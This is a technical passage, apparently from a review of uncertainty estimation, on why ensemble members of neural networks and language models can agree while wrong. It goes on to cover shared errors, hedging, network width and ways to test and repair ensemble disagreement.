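Models from different companies are trained separately, but often on similar text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. It counts only questions that both models got wrong, because two accurate models often agree by both being right.

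| | HELM leaderboard | Hugging Face leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 60% | 42.3% |
| Expected if wrong answers were random | 33.3% | 12.7% |

An ensemble of two HELM models that compared only their chosen answers would show no disagreement on 60 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, every pair of models agreed more often than chance. A Google model and a Writer model chose the same option on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

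Models made more similar errors if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. Each factor was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement on the Hugging Face leaderboard. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after accounting for these factors. On HELM, the regression predicts about 13 percentage points more agreement when both models are one standard deviation above average in accuracy. Replacing the members of an ensemble with more accurate models may therefore reduce errors but make the remaining ones harder to detect.

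The comparison with random answers probably overstates how much of this agreement comes from similar training. Question writers often include a tempting wrong option, and even models trained on quite different text might choose it. But the shared error is equally hard to detect from disagreement, whatever caused it.

Larger groups of models can also agree on a wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models answered incorrectly. Random guessing would give the most popular wrong option about 23 per cent of the votes. The actual share varied widely between questions, and on some questions all 37 models chose the same wrong option.

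Mixing model families may reduce shared mistakes less than it reduces error correlation. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs of classifiers that read the models' internal activations. Error correlation was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs across families, but the share of false claims that both classifiers in a pair accepted was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9 per cent rather than 9.8 per cent.

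### Errors that repeated sampling misses

Disagreement between companies' models can still reveal errors that a single model repeats with confidence. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, tested this with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma, Granite, Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The ten tasks included answering questions, translating and summarising. For each model, they calculated three scores:

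- **Aleatoric:** 1 minus the average similarity among the model's own answers.
- **Total:** 1 minus the average similarity between the model's answers and those of all five models.
- **Epistemic:** the total score minus the aleatoric one.

They measured similarity by comparing numerical representations of the answers' meanings. In the simplest case, similarity is 1 if two answers have the same meaning and 0 otherwise. With enough samples, the epistemic score averaged over the five models then equals the summed variance of their answer probabilities, which is the squared-error counterpart of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If one of two models always answers "head" and the other always answers "tail", the aleatoric score is 0 and the epistemic score is 0.5.

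In the main comparison, each score used ten answers. The aleatoric score used ten from one model, and the total score used two from each of the five models. Hamidieh and colleagues calculated the probability that a random wrong answer scores higher than a random correct one, which would be 0.5 by chance. Averaged over the five models, this probability was higher for the total score on every task. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, it rose from 0.58 with the aleatoric score to 0.73 with the total score. It rose from 0.74 to 0.87 on translation from German, but only from 0.53 to 0.56 on TruthfulQA, where questions can have many acceptable answers.

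More samples from a single model didn't close the gap. The table shows the results on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions:

| Model tested | 5 answers from that model | 20 answers from that model | 1 answer from each of 5 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Mistral | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Qwen | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Gemma | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Granite | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.90 |

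The epistemic score was most useful when a model kept giving similar answers. Among the 5 per cent of cases with the lowest aleatoric scores, it was significantly higher for wrong answers than for correct ones. On its own, it was often a poor guide to errors and ranked them worse than the aleatoric score on most tasks. The two scores work best together because models are also often wrong when their answers vary, which the aleatoric score measures.

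The method relies on models agreeing when they are right and disagreeing when they are wrong. It did best on tasks where the models succeeded on the same questions. Kim and colleagues found that models' wrong answers often coincide, but their questions offered only a few options. Free-form questions allow many different mistakes, which may explain why comparing models worked well here. The comparison still can't detect a mistake that all five models make, and Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that models with similar training data can make the epistemic score too low. The experiments also used only 100 questions per task, and another language model judged most of the answers.

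### Patterns that look like missing knowledge

Disagreement among language models may also be unrelated to what they know. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for evidence of missing knowledge in the pattern of errors. If several questions require the same fact, a model that lacks it should fail them all, so across an ensemble the answers to those questions should tend to be right or wrong together. Ali measured the strength of such patterns using the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix between questions.

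Ali first tested single models, whose knowledge is the same every time they answer. In 12 experiments with independently sampled answers, the test detected no groups of questions that a model got right or wrong together. Such groups did appear when all the questions in a pass shared a random seed, because the sampler then used the same random numbers for every question, so a draw that favoured "B" favoured it throughout the pass. Giving all questions in a pass the same worked examples also created groups, in one case because the model copied the answer letters from the examples. Ali therefore recommends a separate seed for each sampled answer.

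In the other experiment, Ali gave 24 models 500 multiple-choice questions and repeated each one four times, moving the options so that the correct answer appeared under every letter. Apart from differences in overall ability, the strongest pattern depended on the letter of the correct answer and hardly at all on the question. Most of the pattern's excess strength came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" in 81 per cent of its replies to the original questions. Removing this model reduced the pattern's eigenvalue from 49.9 to 35.0, within the range that differences in ability could explain. Removing any other single model left it between 47.1 and 52.4.

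A letter preference can affect the Jensen-Shannon divergence in the same way. Suppose two models have no information about a question with four options. One gives "A" a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest equally, while the other gives every letter 0.25. Their divergence is 0.238 nats, but it is unrelated to the question's content. If each option is placed in all four positions and each model's probabilities for it are averaged, both models give every option 0.25. The divergence then falls to zero, although neither model can identify the answer.

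Two models that both prefer option "A" will agree on many questions that neither can answer. Such preferences could explain some of the matching errors in Kim and colleagues' data.

Ali then counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in all four positions, which largely removes the effect of letter preferences on guesses. The remaining pattern was barely stronger than differences in ability alone would produce, and it depended on a few models, including two pairs of near-duplicates. The test could have missed shared gaps in knowledge. In simulations with a second ability half as important as overall ability, it detected the second ability only about a fifth of the time.

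## Agreement caused by members that each hedge

Members can also agree without sharing a mistake, because each has already averaged over the possible answers. Two members that give "head" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have a pooled prediction of 0.5 and a disagreement of 0.368 nats. If both are replaced by models that predict 0.5, the pooled prediction stays the same, but the disagreement drops to zero. The mean member entropy rises by 0.368 nats, so this uncertainty is now counted as aleatoric. Training with log loss encourages this hedging, because predicting 0.5 minimizes the expected loss when, given the model's information, the true probability is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1.

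Andreas Kirsch (2021) raised the problem in a note on out-of-distribution inputs. Ideally, a classifier with ten classes would give each class a probability of 0.1 on such an input. If ten members instead each give a different class a probability of 1, their disagreement is 2.303 nats, the maximum. If they all learn to give the ideal answer, their disagreement falls to zero, although the pooled prediction and its entropy stay the same. Many detection methods train on examples of unfamiliar inputs, which can have this effect. Improving the members can therefore make disagreement a worse detector, while pooled entropy still works.

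### Ensembles of ensembles

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* begins with a case in which the averaging is explicit. Sort a set of models into groups of equal size, average the predictions within each group, and treat each average as one member of a new ensemble. The disagreement among the original models then splits in two:

H(p̄) − mean H(p_m) = [H(p̄) − mean H(p̄_g)] + [mean H(p̄_g) − mean H(p_m)],

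where p̄_g is the average prediction of group g. The first bracket is the disagreement between groups, and the second is the average disagreement within them. This is the chain rule for mutual information again, with the group's index as J. Regrouping the models changes both parts but not their sum.

If the models are independent samples from one distribution, each group's average approaches the mean of that distribution as the group grows. The groups' predictions therefore converge, and the first bracket goes to zero. When the predictions are close together, doubling the group size halves the variance of each group's average, which roughly halves the disagreement between groups.

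A small ensemble underestimates the mutual information, on average, by the amount that a large collection of such ensembles would disagree with one another. For ensembles of five posterior samples, each at 0.9 or 0.1, this amount is 0.069 nats.

Kirsch trained 24 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and regrouped them in different ways. The disagreement between groups fell as the groups grew, although the networks themselves were unchanged. A simple example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 12 of 24 models predict 0.9, the other 12 predict 0.1, and the groups form at random:

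| Groups | Average disagreement between groups | Average disagreement within groups |
|---|---|---|
| 24 groups of 1 | 0.368 | 0 |
| 12 groups of 2 | 0.176 | 0.192 |
| 6 groups of 4 | 0.075 | 0.293 |
| 4 groups of 6 | 0.044 | 0.324 |
| 2 groups of 12 | 0.014 | 0.354 |

Every row has the same models and the same pooled prediction, but someone who saw only the two averages in the last row would find almost no epistemic uncertainty. Part of that drop comes from having only two groups, since the divergence among many groups of 12 would be about 0.027 nats. The M/(M − 1) correction can make up for the small number of groups, but not for the averaging within them.

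### Wider networks disagree less

Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network may similarly contain many smaller networks that would give different answers on their own, with its output acting as their average. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles, and its members would disagree less as they became wider.

In Kirsch's experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, mutual information fell as the networks became wider, but detection of unfamiliar images improved slightly, from 0.824 to 0.848, where 0.5 is chance. Both can happen because this measure of detection depends only on how the score ranks the images. If disagreement falls from 0.10 to 0.010 nats on unfamiliar images and from 0.02 to 0.001 on familiar ones, the score still separates the two groups perfectly, but a fixed threshold of 0.05 no longer flags the unfamiliar images.

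Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, varied both the width of the networks and the amount of training data. They trained ensembles of ten networks with two hidden layers and expected large networks with little data to disagree most, since such networks can fit the data in many ways. On MNIST, disagreement fell with more data, as expected, but it also fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, disagreement was low for large networks with little data. They call this unexpectedly low disagreement the "epistemic uncertainty hole".

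In an ensemble of ten larger image networks, disagreement on CIFAR-10 test images likewise rose with the number of training images up to about a thousand, then began to fall. With very little training data, disagreement was about the same for correct and incorrect predictions, so it didn't help find errors.

For the networks with two hidden layers, Fellaji and Pennerath also tested whether disagreement could separate CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers. Large networks with plenty of data did this well, which fits Kirsch's result on MNIST. Large networks with little data did worse than chance because they disagreed less on the house numbers than on the familiar CIFAR-10 images. Small networks with plenty of data also did worse than chance, but the hole doesn't explain their result.

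The larger networks were usually more accurate, so generally poor training doesn't explain their agreement. But each CIFAR-10 network made 200 passes through its training data, so networks with less data also received fewer updates. Some of those networks may have agreed because their predictions were still close to their starting values, which are often nearly uniform. These experiments can't distinguish that explanation from internal averaging.

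### Whether a wide network averages internally

Kirsch extends the hypothesis to infinite width, where all the members would become identical and their disagreement would vanish. This has been proved for random-feature models, which are networks whose hidden units keep their random initial weights while training changes only the output weights. In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) proved that when such models have more hidden units than training examples, the average of infinitely many of them makes the same predictions as a single infinitely wide one. With finitely many parameters, an ensemble and a single wide model of the same total size also make similar predictions.

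The variance among the members is therefore the expected squared difference between one member and the infinitely wide model. If narrow models predict 8 and 12 equally often, the infinitely wide model predicts 10 and the variance is 4, whether the right answer is 10 or 50. Dern and colleagues conclude that the variance measures how much extra width would change a prediction, and that in general it can't be interpreted as uncertainty. They cite earlier experiments with real image networks, where an ensemble of four made predictions that correlated strongly with those of a single network four times as wide, on both familiar and unfamiliar images.

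However, infinitely wide networks don't always become identical. He and colleagues give a formula for the output of such a network after training with squared error:

f(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Y + [f₀(x) − Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ f₀(X)].

Here X and Y are the training inputs and labels, and f₀ is the randomly initialized network's function before training. The kernel Θ measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. The first term is the same for every member, but the bracketed part depends on the random initialization, even at infinite width.

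With a single training input x₁, the bracket becomes f₀(x) − c f₀(x₁), where c = Θ(x, x₁)/Θ(x₁, x₁). If the initial outputs have a variance of 1 and a correlation of r between the two inputs, the variance among trained members is

1 + c² − 2cr.

At the training input, c and r are both 1 and the variance is zero. If both are 0.5, the variance is 0.75. For an input unrelated to x₁, both are zero and the variance is still 1.

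The two results differ because the output weights start at different values. Dern and colleagues start them at zero, so f₀ is zero and the bracketed term disappears. With the usual random output weights, the term remains and the members' disagreement depends on the initial scale, as in the linear models with more weights than examples. The choice of initial weights therefore partly determines whether very wide members become identical. Both results concern numerical predictions, so neither establishes what happens to classifiers trained with log loss.

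Kirsch looked for internal averaging directly by masking different parts of a single network trained on MNIST. The sub-networks disagreed, so masking one network could provide some of the disagreement that an ensemble of wide networks lacks. In the simplest case, a network's two halves predict 0.9 and 0.1, and its full output is their average, 0.5. Masking each half in turn reveals the two predictions, which have a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.368 nats.

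This suggests, but doesn't show, that the halves represent rival hypotheses. Parts of a network that trained together may disagree because each lacks something the other normally supplies. Also, the chain rule applies to plain averages of probabilities, but a real network combines its parts before converting the result into probabilities, so the rule is only an analogy here.

Graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules and road maps, update each node's features using those of its neighbours. This averaging tends to make nearby nodes more alike. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) found that independently trained ensemble members converge to very similar predictions. They also derived a bound on the variance among members that links this similarity to the smoothing of node features. Using five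 networks instead of one raised the likelihood of the test labels by less than 1 per cent in classification and typically by about 5 per cent in regression, compared with about 20 per cent on classic image benchmarks.

But members that resemble each other can be overconfident rather than cautious. In one task from Vieira and colleagues, networks predicted traffic speeds on roads without sensors. The ensemble's log loss was 2.39 nats, worse than the 1.37 of a baseline that made the same prediction for every road. Its members were overconfident, and their predictions were too similar for averaging to correct this. The task itself didn't explain the poor result, since a Bayesian version of the network scored 1.32 and a Gaussian process designed for graphs scored 0.98.

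### Two requirements for an epistemic estimate

The findings about width are puzzling only if larger models ought to disagree more. Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, make this one of two requirements for any measure of epistemic uncertainty:

- It should not rise as the training data grow.
- It should not fall as the model becomes more complex.

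For an exact posterior, mutual information meets the first requirement on average. If Y is the label to predict and Y′ a new training label, learning Y′ reduces the mutual information between Y and the parameters by an expected

I(Y; Y′) − I(Y; Y′ | θ),

given the inputs and the data so far. The second term is zero because the labels are independent once the parameters are known, and the first is never negative. The random curve from *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, where more data increased the mutual information, doesn't contradict this. In that example, the hidden cause was only the curve's amplitude, and two points on a curve remain related even when its amplitude is known.

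The case for the second requirement is weaker. It does hold for a standard Bayesian linear regression with d uncorrelated features, where the average epistemic variance after n examples is

d / (1/σ₀² + n/σ²),

with σ₀² as the prior variance of each weight and σ² as the noise variance. If both variances are 1, nine examples leave a variance of 0.5 with five features and 1 with ten.

A larger model can still have less mutual information, even with an exact posterior. Suppose a small model is equally likely to give "head" a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, so its mutual information is 0.368 nats. A larger model adds a switch that is equally likely to be on or off. With the switch off, the model works as before, and with it on, the prediction is always 0.5. Before any data arrive, the larger model's mutual information is only 0.184 nats. Fellaji and colleagues acknowledge that their general result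 compares a model only with a weighted average of its smaller versions, not with each one. A drop in disagreement as width increases therefore doesn't prove an error by itself.

They tested both requirements on networks of increasing width, trained on between 0.5 and 100 per cent of three image datasets. They also proposed a training method, the conflictual loss, that gives each member a slight preference for a different class. The member assigned to class c minimises

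−Σ [ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ) + λ ln p(c | xᵢ)], summed over the training examples i.

They set λ to 0.05, which is equivalent to adding one false example of class c for every 20 real examples. Each ensemble had ten members. The table shows how often a step to more data or a larger network changed the average disagreement in the required direction.

| Dataset | Lower with more data, ordinary ensemble | Lower with more data, conflictual loss | Higher with a larger network, ordinary ensemble | Higher with a larger network, conflictual loss |
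|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 100% | 0% | 96% |
| House numbers | 88% | 97% | 17% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 42% | 98% | 15% | 100% |

Fellaji and colleagues argue that a violation of the first requirement must come from a poor approximation of the posterior, since exact mutual information meets it on average. That is a likely cause, but their theorem averages over labels drawn from the model's predictive distribution. If the real labels are unlikely under that distribution, even exact mutual information can rise, as it did when a tail followed a head for the coin with a bias of 0.9 or 0.1.

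The conflictual loss nearly always meets both requirements, but it also creates disagreement where nothing is left to learn. Suppose all images of a certain kind show the digit 3, and ten members fit them as well as the loss allows. The member assigned to "3" gives that label a probability of 1. Each of the others gives it 0.952 and its own class 0.048. Their disagreement is 0.099 nats. More data does not lower it, because the number of false examples grows in proportion to the number of real ones, whereas the influence of a true prior would fade as data accumulated.

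The new loss didn't reduce accuracy, but it had mixed effects on how useful disagreement was. The average score for detecting unfamiliar images, taken over all network and dataset sizes, rose from 0.69 to 0.74 for networks trained on CIFAR-10 but fell from 0.88 to 0.86 for those trained on MNIST. Disagreement became slightly worse at identifying wrong predictions on these two datasets and clearly worse on house numbers, where the score fell from 0.83 to 0.78. An estimate can therefore change as it should when data and models grow without getting better at identifying errors.

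### Networks trained on many tasks

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* gives the clearest proof that hedging eliminates disagreement, using networks that learn from many related problems. It returns to the hidden-bit problem, in which data from region A reveal nothing about the bit that determines the labels in region B. A network trains on a long series of these problems, each with its own hidden bit, and in each one must predict a label from region B after seeing data from region A. Since the network can't observe the bit, its best prediction is again 0.5.

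Theorem 5 of the paper generalises this under three conditions:

- The networks can represent the prediction with the lowest expected log loss, and that prediction is unique.
- With enough training, a network gets arbitrarily close to this prediction from almost any random seed.
- The measure of spread is bounded, changes continuously with the predictions and is zero when all members agree. The Jensen-Shannon divergence meets this condition.

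The expected disagreement then approaches zero for any number of members. All the members converge to the same predictor, so by continuity their disagreement approaches zero, and because it is bounded, its average over random seeds does too. The mutual information doesn't change, because it depends on the problem and not on the training algorithm.

The paper's test of the theorem used ensembles of eight small networks. Each network received 12 random bits, which stood for the labels from region A, and predicted one label from region B. Every training step used 256 new problems. The disagreement, averaged over ten repeats, fell from 0.231 nats after 10 steps to 0.00035 after 30,000, while the true mutual information stayed at 0.368. At the end, the members' predictions typically differed from 0.5 by only about 1.3 percentage points. The early disagreement was closer to the mutual information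 only by accident, since it came from the networks' random initial weights.

As in the exclusive-or problem, a calibration check would find nothing wrong. But here a richer model wouldn't help, because the networks already make the best possible predictions from the data they receive. It is a mistake to treat their agreement as evidence that only noise remains, because someone who knew the bit could predict much better.

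### Which systems this applies to

An ordinary ensemble trains on a single dataset, so there is only one hidden bit. If all the examples come from region A, the training loss doesn't depend on what a network predicts in region B, so training doesn't push the members towards 0.5 there. Their predictions in region B depend on their initial weights and on how they extend what they learned in region A. They may disagree too much or too little, but they don't learn to hedge by seeing the bit vary. If the dataset included labels from region B, the members would learn the bit's value instead.

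*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* names three kinds of system to which its theorem applies. Meta-trained models train on many tasks so that they can learn a new one quickly. Prior-fitted networks train on artificial datasets drawn from a chosen prior, and can then predict labels for a new dataset without further training. In-context predictors infer a task from examples in their input. In all three, training rewards a prediction that averages over every possibility the input leaves open, so training more copies from different seeds is a poor way to estimate their epistemic uncertainty.

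Large language models face something like both situations. The meaning of "kichwa" is the same in every document, so a model can learn it from repeated examples, as it would from one dataset. The name of a stranger's dog changes from one document to the next. When the text doesn't reveal the name, the best prediction spreads probability over common names, and well-trained models should all learn roughly the same spread. Their disagreement would then be close to zero, even though the dog's owner knows the answer.

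Real language models are still far from the limit in which all members make the same prediction. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that the spread among members falls only slowly as the models grow, and the theorem doesn't predict how fast it should fall.

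## Testing an ensemble and repairing it

Ensemble members can agree because they have all learned the right answer, because they all make the same mistake, or because they all spread probability over several answers in a similar way. Disagreement is low in all three cases, so someone deciding whether to rely on an ensemble has to compare its disagreement with something else. These comparisons require labelled data that the members were not trained on, and several also require more training runs.

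### Withhold part of the training data

One way to test an ensemble is to retrain every member without a class or range of inputs that resembles what the ensemble might receive in use, then measure the members' disagreement on the withheld inputs. The original ensemble's disagreement on the same inputs provides a baseline, because some inputs are hard even for members trained on them.

Withholding a range of inputs from training is more informative than withholding a class, because the withheld inputs still have a correct label that the members know, so their loss can be measured. When a class is withheld, none of the labels the members know is correct. *DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by giving the network a separate yes-or-no output for each class, so the correct answer for an unknown object is "no" on every output. The logistic regressions with weights of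 1 and 3 would fail a withheld-range test, because their disagreement falls almost to zero far outside their training data.

With ten classes and five members, withholding one class at a time takes 50 training runs, and withholding two at a time takes 25.

If disagreement rises, the ensemble can detect this kind of unfamiliar input, but it may miss others. The digit classifiers mentioned earlier disagreed on many letters but agreed on "I". The test can also be too easy if the members share a pretrained network. That network may have been trained on the withheld class, so its features may distinguish that class better than they would something new.

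### Compare disagreement with measured error

The next step is to calculate the rank correlation between disagreement and log loss on held-out inputs, separately for inputs near the training data and far from it. Mixing the two groups can produce a high correlation by itself. If disagreement and loss are both higher for every unfamiliar input than for any familiar one, but are unrelated within each group, the overall rank correlation is 0.75 when the groups are the same size. The separation matters in practice too, since in the simulator of a running animal the correlation almost vanished when the actions were random.

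Detecting unfamiliar inputs is also easier than ranking them by error. Lahlou and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on photographs of house numbers. A deep ensemble's uncertainty score separated the two kinds of image well (0.933, where chance is 0.5), but its rank correlation with the loss on unfamiliar images was only 0.381.

Some of the measured loss comes from noise in the data. A fair coin has an expected loss of 0.693 nats and should produce no disagreement, so even a good ensemble can have a weak correlation between disagreement and loss on noisy data. It therefore helps to plot accuracy against disagreement and pooled entropy together. *Looking at the posterior* (Linander, Balabanov and colleagues, 2022) does this for three kinds of network, using greyscale CIFAR-10 images with varying levels of added noise. The accuracy of a fully connected network mainly followed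 pooled entropy, while that of a convolutional network followed both measures equally. For an attention-based network, lower disagreement went with higher accuracy, but pooled entropy made no difference at a given level of disagreement. A rule for combining the two measures therefore has to be refitted for each architecture and dataset.

A strong correlation doesn't show that the level is right, since dividing every disagreement by ten would leave the ranking unchanged.

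### Compare it with a single model's entropy

A single network's entropy takes much less computation than an ensemble's disagreement, so disagreement needs to add information that entropy doesn't. One can test this by sorting the inputs into groups with similar mean member entropy, then comparing the disagreement on familiar and unfamiliar inputs within each group.

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) made this comparison with ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. The unfamiliar images came from new or corrupted versions of these datasets, with the same classes. Average disagreement was higher on the unfamiliar images, but among images with the same member entropy, it was almost the same for familiar and unfamiliar ones. The difference was usually a few per cent or not statistically significant, whether disagreement was measured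 by summed variance or by Jensen-Shannon divergence.

An example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose disagreement is 0.02 nats on every input with low member entropy and 0.15 on every input with high member entropy. If 10 per cent of familiar inputs and 50 per cent of unfamiliar ones have high entropy, average disagreement is 0.033 nats on the familiar inputs and 0.085 on the unfamiliar ones. Disagreement then appears to detect unfamiliar inputs, but it adds no information beyond the members' entropy.

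Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four networks with one larger network of similar accuracy. Both outperformed a single small network, mostly on the same images. Their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on unfamiliar ones, so a larger single model is a useful second baseline. Abe and colleagues conclude that ensemble members should not be treated as true posterior samples, because exact Bayesian inference did give higher variance on unfamiliar inputs at the same noise level.

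*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) argues that ensembles perform exact posterior averaging if the prior is also learned from the data. A prior chosen to make the training data as likely as possible puts all its weight on the parameters that fit best, and the posterior is then the same as the prior. This gives ensembles a Bayesian interpretation, but it doesn't make their disagreement a better measure of ignorance. For the coin with seven heads in ten tosses, such a prior puts all its weight on a bias of 0.7, so the mutual information is already zero.

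The test set should include ambiguous inputs, because otherwise entropy looks better than it is. If two members give "kichwa" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for "head", each has an entropy of 0.325 nats, so either one alone would make the word look less uncertain than a fair coin. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) prove in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* that when two inputs have the same pooled entropy but different disagreement, at least one member has lower entropy on the input with more disagreement. They also trained networks on handwritten digits selected for labelling from a pool with 60 ambiguous images for every clear one. Selecting by a single network's entropy never raised accuracy above about 50 per cent, while selecting by an ensemble's disagreement did much better.

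Even if disagreement beats both baselines, it may miss errors that all the members share, because the baselines can miss them too.

### Retrain with more data and wider members

One test is to train the ensemble on, say, 10, 30 and 100 per cent of the data and at several widths, keeping the number of training updates fixed, and to measure the members' disagreement and the pooled prediction's log loss on the same held-out inputs. The irreducible loss is the same in every run, so any change in log loss is a change in excess loss.

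Suppose that making the members four times as wide reduces disagreement from 0.10 to 0.02 nats, but log loss only from 0.50 to 0.48. Most of the 0.08-nat fall in disagreement can't be new knowledge, because loss fell by only 0.02 nats. A likely cause is that each member has begun to average over answers that the members used to disagree on. Another test is to vary the scale of the initial weights. If this changes disagreement but not loss, the level of disagreement depends on the training settings rather than the evidence.

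Ensemble members can disagree less with more data even when they can't represent the right answer, as with logistic regressions on the exclusive-or problem. Disagreement can also fall with more data because the training method creates it artificially, as the conflictual loss does. Many papers still treat the fall as a success. *JUCAL*, for instance, reports that the epistemic estimate of its recalibrated ensembles of 50 fell on all six text datasets when the training data grew tenfold, and presents this as agreement with theory.

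### Test whether more of the same data would help

When the task's prior is known, as it is for networks trained on artificial problems, it may be possible to calculate the true mutual information and compare the ensemble's disagreement with it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* adds a test of whether more of the same data could reduce the epistemic uncertainty.

The null hypothesis is that the training data can't distinguish the hidden causes that matter for the prediction. If this is true, more training data can't lower the expected mutual information, so a clear fall is evidence against it. Suppose the prior contains C possible causes. The test has four steps:

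1. Generate m₁ datasets of size n₁ and m₂ datasets of a larger size n₂.
2. Calculate the exact mutual information for each dataset, and average it for each size.
3. Compute a margin of error for each average, tᵢ = ln C × √[ln(2/α) / (2mᵢ)].
4. Reject the null hypothesis if the average for n₂ is below the average for n₁ by more than t₁ + t₂.

The margins come from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that an average of bounded values differs from its expected value by more than a given amount. These margins keep the probability of a false rejection at or below α.

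The paper evaluated the test on random curves, using α = 0.05, two causes, and 8,000 datasets each of sizes 2 and 24. The margins add up to 0.02105 nats. When the causes differed only outside the range of the training data, the test rejected the null hypothesis in none of ten runs. When they also differed inside that range, mutual information fell by about 0.036 nats and the test rejected the null hypothesis in all ten.

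A rejection shows that ordinary data can reduce the uncertainty, but not that the ensemble measures it correctly. Failing to reject doesn't prove that ordinary data are useless, because a slow fall can be smaller than the margins. Detecting a fall of 0.01 nats would take about 35,000 datasets of each size. The choice of sizes also matters, because the uncertainty can rise before it falls. In one of the paper's examples, mutual information rose until there were about 12 training points, then fell.

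An ensemble's disagreement can't replace the exact values in this test. The disagreement may fall because the members converge on the same hedged prediction, and the test would then reject a true hypothesis.

### Why good calibration can't reveal the problem

The members pass a calibration check in both the exclusive-or problem and the hidden-bit problem. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) uses X-rays to show how a model can pass this check while missing information in its inputs. Suppose a model gives many scans a 50 per cent chance that the bone needs a cast. Every scan might be truly ambiguous, or half might clearly show that a cast is needed and half that it isn't, with the model unable to tell them apart. With one label per scan, the labels split evenly in both cases, so the model is perfectly calibrated in both.

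Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, found the same problem in a trained ensemble. They used CIFAR-10 images that had each been labelled by more than 50 people, so they could compare the predicted probabilities with the proportion of people who chose each label. When they made the task harder by adding classes and scrambling the centre of each image, the average squared error of the ensemble's probabilities rose from 0.053 to 0.148. Its calibration error stayed at 0.03 and the variance among its eight members stayed at 0.014, so neither measure reflected the increase.

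### Measure how unfamiliar the input is

If the tests reveal false agreement, more varied members may help, but some repairs work even when the members still agree. One is to measure how far an input lies from the training data. Mukhoti and colleagues do this with a single network, using the features from its last convolutional layer. After training, they fit a normal distribution to the features of each class and compute the density

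q(z) = Σ q(z | y) q(y), summed over the labels y,

where z is the input's feature vector and q(y) is the share of training examples with label y. A low density means that the input is unfamiliar.

This fails if the network gives unfamiliar inputs the same features as familiar ones, a problem called feature collapse. Two safeguards are used to prevent it: residual connections, which add each block's output to its input, and spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can stretch differences between inputs. The table gives the probability that each score ranks a random image of an unknown object above a random ordinary ImageNet photograph. The VGG-16 network has neither safeguard.

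| Network | Entropy of one network | Disagreement of three networks | Feature density of one network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.507 | 0.555 | 0.594 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 0.504 | 0.580 | 0.632 |
| VGG-16 | 0.505 | 0.566 | 0.517 |

Density was also useful for choosing which handwritten digits to label. Choosing by density needed 160 labels to reach 90 per cent accuracy, compared with 155 for the disagreement of three networks and 245 for one network's entropy. The density method needs only one trained network and one further pass through the training data.

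A density score is most useful when ensemble members all extend the same trend too far. It can't detect the error in the exclusive-or problem, because all four inputs are common in the training data. It also wrongly flags inputs where extrapolation is justified, as with the component that is sure to fail at 500 °C. Because the score isn't an amount of uncertainty in nats, it can supplement the measured disagreement but can't correct its value.

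### Train a second model to predict the error

Lahlou and colleagues estimate excess loss directly. They measure the main model's loss on examples it didn't train on, then train a second model to predict that loss from the input. The estimate is

u(x) = e(x) − a(x),

where e(x) is the predicted loss and a(x) is an estimate of the label noise. With log loss and exact values, u(x) equals the KL divergence from the true label probabilities to the prediction, which includes mistakes that all members share.

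The noise estimate a(x) must be independent of the ensemble. In the exclusive-or problem, the predicted loss is 0.693 nats and the true noise is zero, so u is correctly 0.693. Subtracting the members' mean entropy, which is also 0.693, would wrongly reduce u to zero. If no independent estimate exists, a(x) can be set to zero, which makes u an upper limit on the excess loss.

The second model also needs examples of errors on unfamiliar inputs. Lahlou and colleagues create them by dividing the training classes into groups, withholding each group in turn and recording the errors on it. The second model takes an estimate of data density and a measure of model variance as further inputs. On the house-number photographs, its rank correlation with the loss was 0.426, compared with 0.381 for the deep ensemble. On a task of predicting how well pairs of cancer drugs work together, an ensemble consistently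 underestimated its errors, while the second model got their order of magnitude right.

Training takes about as much compute as training an ensemble of five networks. The predicted errors are least reliable for inputs unlike anything in the withheld groups, so the method can warn about more kinds of input, but not all.

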